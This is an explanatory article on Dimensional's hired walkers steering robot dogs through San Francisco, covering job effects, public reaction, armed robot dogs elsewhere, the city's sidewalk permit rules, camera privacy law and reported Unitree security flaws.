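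Whether Undaunted takes work from guards is disputed. Hunyar quotes the company's website as promising to improve safety "without replacing human jobs", but its marketing promotes the robots as replacements for guards. Urbanize Atlanta prints a tagline claiming that the robots can do anything human guards can do, only better. In a testimonial that Hunyar found, an executive at one property company praises Undaunted for costing a fraction of what guard firms charge. AJC's *A robot dog patrols an Atlanta apartment* (2026) also presents the robot as working in place of a human guard.

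Some of these properties would probably not have hired a guard. Dinner told WSB-TV that the company places robots at affordable housing, and a landlord who can spend $3,000 a month cannot spend $20,000. In those cases the robot creates remote work without eliminating a local job. No published figures show how many customers would otherwise have hired a guard. Undaunted's fleet is growing quickly, from nearly 90 robots in service in May 2026 to 134 by late October, according to 95.5 WSB's *Robot dog helps lead police to arrest metro Atlanta murder suspect* (2026).

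### Is it good work, and will it last?

Pomichter thinks people should not have to do much of the work he wants to automate. Slabbekoorn quotes him as telling the Times, about lifting and moving heavy things, "It's honestly barbaric that humans are doing these physical tasks." Some accounts have him calling such labor "primitive", but that is a translation back into English of 凤凰网's Chinese version, 太原始了. "Barbaric" is harsher and concerns how people are treated, while "primitive" could simply mean out of date.

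This is partly right. Heavy lifting wears out backs and knees, and few people would choose it if something else paid as well. But "barbaric" doesn't fit every use on Pomichter's list, which also includes guarding buildings. Slabbekoorn also points out that, for now, the robot-dog walkers have to carry heavy objects themselves. And people who rely on moving boxes to pay their rent will be better off without that work only if they find another job.

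High turnover among guards gives Pomichter some support. Annual turnover in the US security guard industry was 89% in 2024, compared with 66% across the private sector, according to a UC Berkeley Labor Center report cited by The Next Web. People who leave a job that fast are not very attached to it. High turnover also lets a company replace guards with robots by leaving vacancies unfilled instead of laying people off, so the job losses would be hard to see. Still, the Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment in the industry, now more than a million people, to stay about flat through 2034. It projects more than 162,000 openings a year, nearly all to replace people who leave.

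An advantage of the walking job is that almost anyone fit enough could get it. Few technology companies offer work on such open terms, and many jobs in San Francisco require a degree. There is nothing shameful about a short job that ends on schedule, and $120 for an afternoon outdoors is useful money for a student or someone between jobs.

Critics object more to what follows the afternoon's work than to the work itself. Slabbekoorn calls the advertisement "dystopian" and counts the walkers among people hired to train their own replacements. Hunyar objects that Undaunted replaces a guard who is known in the neighborhood and earns a decent wage there with a lower-paid stranger on another continent. Slabbekoorn's objection somewhat overstates what the walkers did, since Dimensional may have used the walks mainly to test its software. Hunyar's has better evidence, because Undaunted's founder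 confirms that customers choose operators in the Philippines on price.

As far as anyone knows, the walkers also got nothing lasting from the work. A walker was paid for one afternoon, as is normal for hourly work, but Dimensional can replay the recording repeatedly for years. That reuse is one reason a company needs fewer hours of walking over time.

Research on sidewalk robots suggests that the number of hours is small. Even the thousands of hours of FrodoBots drives that Suomela and colleagues used would keep only two people in full-time work for a little over a year, and repeat walks in the same neighborhood may add little to training. Testing lasts longer because every new version of the software needs another trip around the block. If the further shifts Mara mentions happen, they could be for testing.

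Data labelling for AI is an earlier job of this kind. Companies still pay many people to do it, but individual jobs can end suddenly. Robot walking is designed for people without special skills, and labelling jobs for such people seem to be cut first. In September 2025, xAI laid off about 500 general data annotators and announced that it would hire more specialists.

Safety drivers, who sat in self-driving cars to take over when necessary, are a closer match. Waymo employed them for years and now carries passengers in San Francisco without them. It still needs people to help its cars out of confusing situations, and in February 2026 it told a US Senate committee that some of these workers are in the Philippines. Waymo has replaced a person in each car with a smaller number of people watching many cars from far away.

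Robot dogs could follow the same path quite soon. If they needed a person for only 1.2% of the distance, as FlowPilot did, one remote operator could in theory look after dozens, although several might need help at once. The number of operators could still grow if the number of robots grows faster than the software improves, as may be happening in Atlanta. Operator jobs would be steadier than walking a robot dog for an afternoon, but few are likely to be in San Francisco at $20 an hour.

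## Public reaction, safety and the rules for sidewalks

Only a handful of reactions to the walks are known. According to 凤凰网, the few people who commented on the advertisement treated it as an ordinary job. A resident who sent The New York Times a video of a walk remarked that San Francisco was a weird city and getting weirder. One hostile man went to Dimensional's office and later sent an employee text messages claiming that the robots would be used as weapons, including one that read "Have fun helping slaughter random people you scum."

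Dimensional reported the messages to the police, and there has been no news of an arrest or charge. Pomichter told the Times that the company might face more of this and would then probably need more "patrol dogs" like the one that guards its office.

Maxwell calls the messages threatening and writes of a backlash from "residents", but describes only this one man. The published message is abusive but contains no explicit threat. The unpublished messages may have been worse, and an employee had reason to fear someone who had already come to the office.

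These reactions are almost no evidence of public opinion. People who comment in a jobs group are mostly looking for work, and someone who sends a video to a newspaper already thinks it is worth a story. A walker probably passes hundreds of people over several hours, and nobody recorded what the rest of them thought. A 2026 television clip from ABC7 San Francisco, *Parade of robots crossing road*, has "just another day" in its title, which fits the calm comments but may only be an editor's joke.

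No one has surveyed people in Dogpatch about the robots. The closest field research concerns delivery robots. In *Encountering Autonomous Robots on Public Streets*, Pelikan, Reeves and Cantarutti (2024) studied video recordings and found that people mostly ignored the robots or reacted only briefly, and that the robots got through partly because people made room for them. If that holds for robot dogs, people who reacted to Dimensional's walks mostly just stepped aside.

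San Francisco has reacted much more strongly to a robot before. In 2017 the local branch of the Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (SPCA) rented a security robot from the company Knightscope. It patrolled the sidewalks outside the SPCA's office to keep homeless people from camping there, according to Quartz's *Robots are being used to shoo away homeless people in San Francisco* (2017). *San Francisco Security Robot Fired After Public Outcry* (Morris, 2017) reports that after the story spread, the SPCA received hundreds of messages "inciting violence and vandalism" and gave up the robot. The article, first published in Fortune, adds that the robot cost about $6 an hour when the city's minimum wage was $14.

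People were angry at what the SPCA used the robot for. Dimensional's robots chased nobody away and created a little paid work. If the company later sells robots that guard buildings, as Pomichter hopes it will, people may react more as they did in the SPCA case than as they did to October's walks.

None of the accounts reports a robot dog injuring anyone on a walk. Mara writes that the robots could get confused in crowds, but this seems inconsistent with a person steering them. Maxwell lists several alarming incidents with other robots, all of them humanoids, which are taller and usually much heavier. In one, a cage match in San Francisco, humanoids repeatedly knocked a human participant around, and state regulators later intervened. The more ordinary danger from a 33-pound, knee-high robot is that somebody trips over it, especially somebody who cannot see it.

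### The fear of weapons

The man who sent the texts was right that people arm robot dogs. At a Russian arms fair in August 2022, an exhibitor showed one with a rocket launcher on its back, and observers recognized it as a commercial Unitree model. That October, Unitree, Boston Dynamics and four other robot makers published an open letter pledging not to weaponize their general-purpose robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review what customers planned to do with the robots "when possible".

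The pledge is voluntary and has no outside inspector. It also doesn't apply to buyers, who can arm their robots without Unitree breaking its promise. A company that sells a $2,000 robot to the general public has little chance to find out what each buyer plans to do with it. In 2024 the American company Throwflame began selling a robot dog with a flamethrower for $9,420. The same year, Chinese state television showed a robot dog with an automatic rifle at a military exercise in Cambodia. It looked like a Unitree, though Unitree has denied selling to the Chinese military.

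Ghost Robotics, a Philadelphia company that did not sign the letter, sells robot dogs to armed forces and the police. The American military has tested some of them with rifles. Steinberg (2026), in *Philly's Robot Dogs Are Here. What Could Possibly Go Wrong?*, describes how Pennsylvania police drove an unarmed Vision 60, one of the company's robots, into the back door of a house in 2025 to distract an armed suspect while officers went in. The Vision 60 weighs 105 pounds and costs about $160,000, so it is very different from the robots in Dogpatch.

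There is no evidence that Dimensional is building weapons, and none of the uses Pomichter names is military. The company was not one of the pledge's six original signers, and no report mentions it making a similar promise.

It also could not stop other people from using dimOS on an armed robot if the software's licence is open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, does not accept licences that forbid use in a particular field, including weapons. Software that steers a robot around a parked scooter would also be useful to an army, as would much other free software. The man's accusation therefore fits what a stranger could do with dimOS better than anything Dimensional is known to have done.

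### Two kinds of sidewalk permit

San Francisco has one permit scheme for delivery robots and a broader one for new technology in public places. Supervisor Norman Yee first proposed banning delivery robots but settled for permits, according to Skift (2017). The resulting San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 244-17* (2017) applies to a motorized device that transports "items, products, or any other materials" on sidewalks for commercial purposes without a rider controlling it.

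The delivery rules probably do not cover the walks, because Dimensional's robots delivered nothing. A city lawyer could argue that a camera or a spare battery counts as "materials", but then nearly every machine that moves along a sidewalk would be a delivery robot. Steering by hand does not exempt the robots from this definition, because the walkers walked behind them instead of riding them.

San Francisco's permit scheme for emerging technology very likely applies to robot dogs walked on sidewalks. According to Route Fifty's *San Francisco moves to manage tech testing on its streets* (2019), companies were testing some technologies on city streets without local officials' knowledge or permission. In response, the San Francisco Board of Supervisors' *Ordinance No. 291-19* (2019) made it unlawful to operate an "Emerging Technology Device" on a public sidewalk without a permit, unless state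 or federal law authorizes it.

The definition is very broad, covering physical objects that use new electronic or mobile technology. Its examples include powered devices, "whether wheeled or non-wheeled", for data gathering, testing, commercial use or research. A beta or test version counts as a sign that the technology is new. Dimensional calls dimOS a beta, and Compton calls the walking routes "testing routes". The definition does not depend on whether a person or a program steers the device.

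Dimensional's best counterargument is that the Go2, if that was the model, is a finished product that anyone can buy. If the walkers used Unitree's own controller, the robot may not have run any beta software while they steered it. Read literally, the ordinance might also require a permit from a hobbyist who takes a robot dog around the block, and a court might hesitate to apply it that way. But Dimensional is a company that used the walks to develop a product. The finished-product argument also fails for any walk on a city sidewalk in which an AI agent steered the robot through dimOS.

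The two schemes differ in several ways that would matter to the company:

| | Delivery robots | Emerging technology |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | 3 mph | 3 mph |
| Person nearby | Within 30 feet throughout the test | No fixed distance |
| Number of robots | Three per permit, nine in the whole city | No fixed limit |
| Length of permit | 180 days, with up to two 90-day extensions | Up to 12 months, with one extension of up to 12 |
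| Location | Zones for production, design and repair, away from high-injury streets | Sidewalks with enough room for the robot and for people with disabilities |

San Francisco Public Works' *Autonomous Delivery Devices* gives the same figures for delivery robots. In 2019 the city conditionally approved a test of three robots by the delivery company Postmates under that scheme, according to Automotive Fleet's *San Francisco Grants Postmates Delivery Robot Permission to Test on Sidewalks* (2019). The citywide limit of nine robots would be a serious obstacle for Dimensional, which by Pomichter's count owns more than 100 robot dogs.

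A speed of 3 mph is about 1.3 meters per second, slightly slower than an ordinary walk, so a walker could easily keep to it. Other conditions of the emerging technology permit are harder to meet. The robot must move out of the way when a pedestrian is present, and it may not block curb ramps, driveways or bus stops. A robot controlled by a language model that needs ten seconds for each decision would have trouble meeting these conditions, as would an overheated robot with nobody there to pick it up.

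To get a permit, a company must submit its proposed routes, instructions for stopping the device, proof of insurance and a privacy policy, among other things. It must also post notices at the test site for 20 days. The 2019 ordinance set the initial review fee at $2,006, about the price of one of the robots. The city must also consider each proposal's effect on the labour market, which could be a problem for a founder who wants robots to take over physical work.

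Operating without a required permit can lead to a civil penalty of up to $500 a day or an administrative penalty of up to $1,000 a day for each violation. The ordinance rules out criminal penalties for a company's employees or staff. That would protect walkers employed by Dimensional, but it is less clear whether independent contractors count as "staff".

The news reports mention neither a permit for the walks nor any objection from the city. The ordinance requires Public Works, the department in charge of the permits, to list applications and approved permits on its website, so the city could easily confirm whether it approved one. If the robots crossed Port or parks department land, Dimensional may have needed permission from those agencies instead, which is another reason the exact routes matter.

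In 2017, the city told the SPCA that its patrol robot, which made no deliveries, could not legally use the sidewalk without a permit (Salon, 2017). The broader permit scheme began two years later, so the city would have a stronger legal basis for telling Dimensional the same today.

### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Both schemes still appear to be in force, though some details may have changed since the original ordinances. San Francisco Public Works revised its form for delivery robots in January 2025, and the revised *Application for Revocable Temporary Occupancy Permit* (2025) still allows three devices. In July 2026 the department's website still described the emerging technology permit, its fee and its public comment period.

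Mayor Daniel Lurie has been simplifying other permits, and some of the changes took effect in December 2025. The Public Works Code changes listed in the City of San Francisco's *PermitSF legislation* cover matters such as street trees, parking plans for excavations and commemorative plaques, and do not affect robot dogs.

San Mateo County, just south of the city, has gone further. In August 2026 its supervisors unanimously approved a resolution to regulate commercial humanoid robots that would require, among other things, permits and an emergency kill switch (ABC7 San Francisco, *San Mateo County one of 1st places in US to pass resolution*, 2026). In September they voted 4–0 for a permit system for businesses that use autonomous, AI-controlled robots. The county also wants businesses that replace workers with robots to offer them severance or equally paid jobs, or to pay for their retraining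 (TechSpot, *California county wants businesses replacing workers with robots to offer equal-pay jobs*, 2026).

These rules do not apply in San Francisco. Even in San Mateo County, they might not cover a robot dog that a person steers by hand, since it is neither humanoid nor autonomous. San Francisco's older scheme would cover the walks better because it does not depend on the robot's shape or who controls it.

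### What the cameras record

The recordings of the walks almost certainly show people who never agreed to take part. Dimensional's sample code saves five images a second, so a robot that recorded throughout a six-hour shift would save 108,000 images. Many would show empty pavement, but others would include faces, license plates and the insides of front doors. The reports do not say whether the robots also recorded sound, whether Dimensional blurs faces or how long it keeps the images.

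California law generally lets people film anything visible from a public sidewalk, except for intrusive recording of private life, such as filming through a bedroom window. The state also prohibits recording a confidential conversation without the consent of everyone in it. Two people talking loudly at a bus stop can hardly expect privacy, but it is less clear whether two people talking quietly on a doorstep can. A microphone would therefore create more legal risk for Dimensional than a camera.

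The California Consumer Privacy Act gives people more rights over their data, but only against companies above a certain size or in certain lines of business. It applies to a company that does business in California and meets at least one of these conditions:

- It has more than $26.625 million in annual revenue.
- It buys, sells or shares the personal information of at least 100,000 people or households a year.
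- It gets at least half of its revenue from selling or sharing such information.

Dimensional has not published its revenue, and a two-year-old startup may well be below the first threshold. Filming 100,000 passers-by would not meet the second condition by itself, because that condition covers only buying or selling people's information, or sharing it for targeted advertising. The company may therefore owe pedestrians nothing under this law. If the law did apply, Dimensional would have to tell people what it was collecting and, in many cases, delete their information on request, which would be difficult to arrange with passing strangers.

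The city's permit would fill some of this gap. Besides the privacy policy, it requires an identifier and contact details on each robot, so a pedestrian could at least find out whose camera it was. The permit also creates a privacy problem, because the company has to give the city its test data every month, including photographs. The 2019 ordinance requires the company to combine the data in a way that protects the identity of "end users", but it is unclear whether that includes people who walk past.

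Publishing the recordings would raise more privacy concerns than keeping them. Dimensional already lets anyone download a recorded robot session to test dimOS. If it released a recording of a sidewalk walk the same way without blurring the faces, it could not retrieve the copies people had downloaded.

### Security flaws and US policy on Chinese robots

A robot with a camera is also a privacy risk if someone else can take control of it. In 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported that the older Go1 had an undocumented remote access service that let outsiders reach the robot and its cameras. Later that year they published a flaw in the wireless setup of several newer Unitree robots, including the Go2, that let a nearby attacker take full control of a robot. An infected robot could then spread the attack to others within range. Another group found that Unitree's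 G1 humanoid regularly sent data about its operation to servers in China without notifying the user.

In response to the first flaw, Unitree said hackers had obtained a key to an outside company's service, and it shut the service down. After the second, it said it had finished most of the fixes and would release them in updates. It is unknown whether the robots in Dogpatch had the flaw or the updates, and there are no reports that anyone broke into one. A walker could pick up or switch off a robot that started to misbehave, but would probably not notice a stranger watching through its camera.

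The security findings added to existing political concern about Chinese robots. In May 2025, members of the US House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party asked the government to investigate Unitree, citing its possible links to the Chinese military. In September 2025, the Commerce Department began investigating whether imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. Such investigations can lead to tariffs.

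Neither step banned private companies from using robots they already owned. New tariffs or import limits would still hurt Dimensional more than a company that builds its own machines. An American alternative, Boston Dynamics' Spot, costs roughly 90 to 150 times as much as the robots used on the walks.
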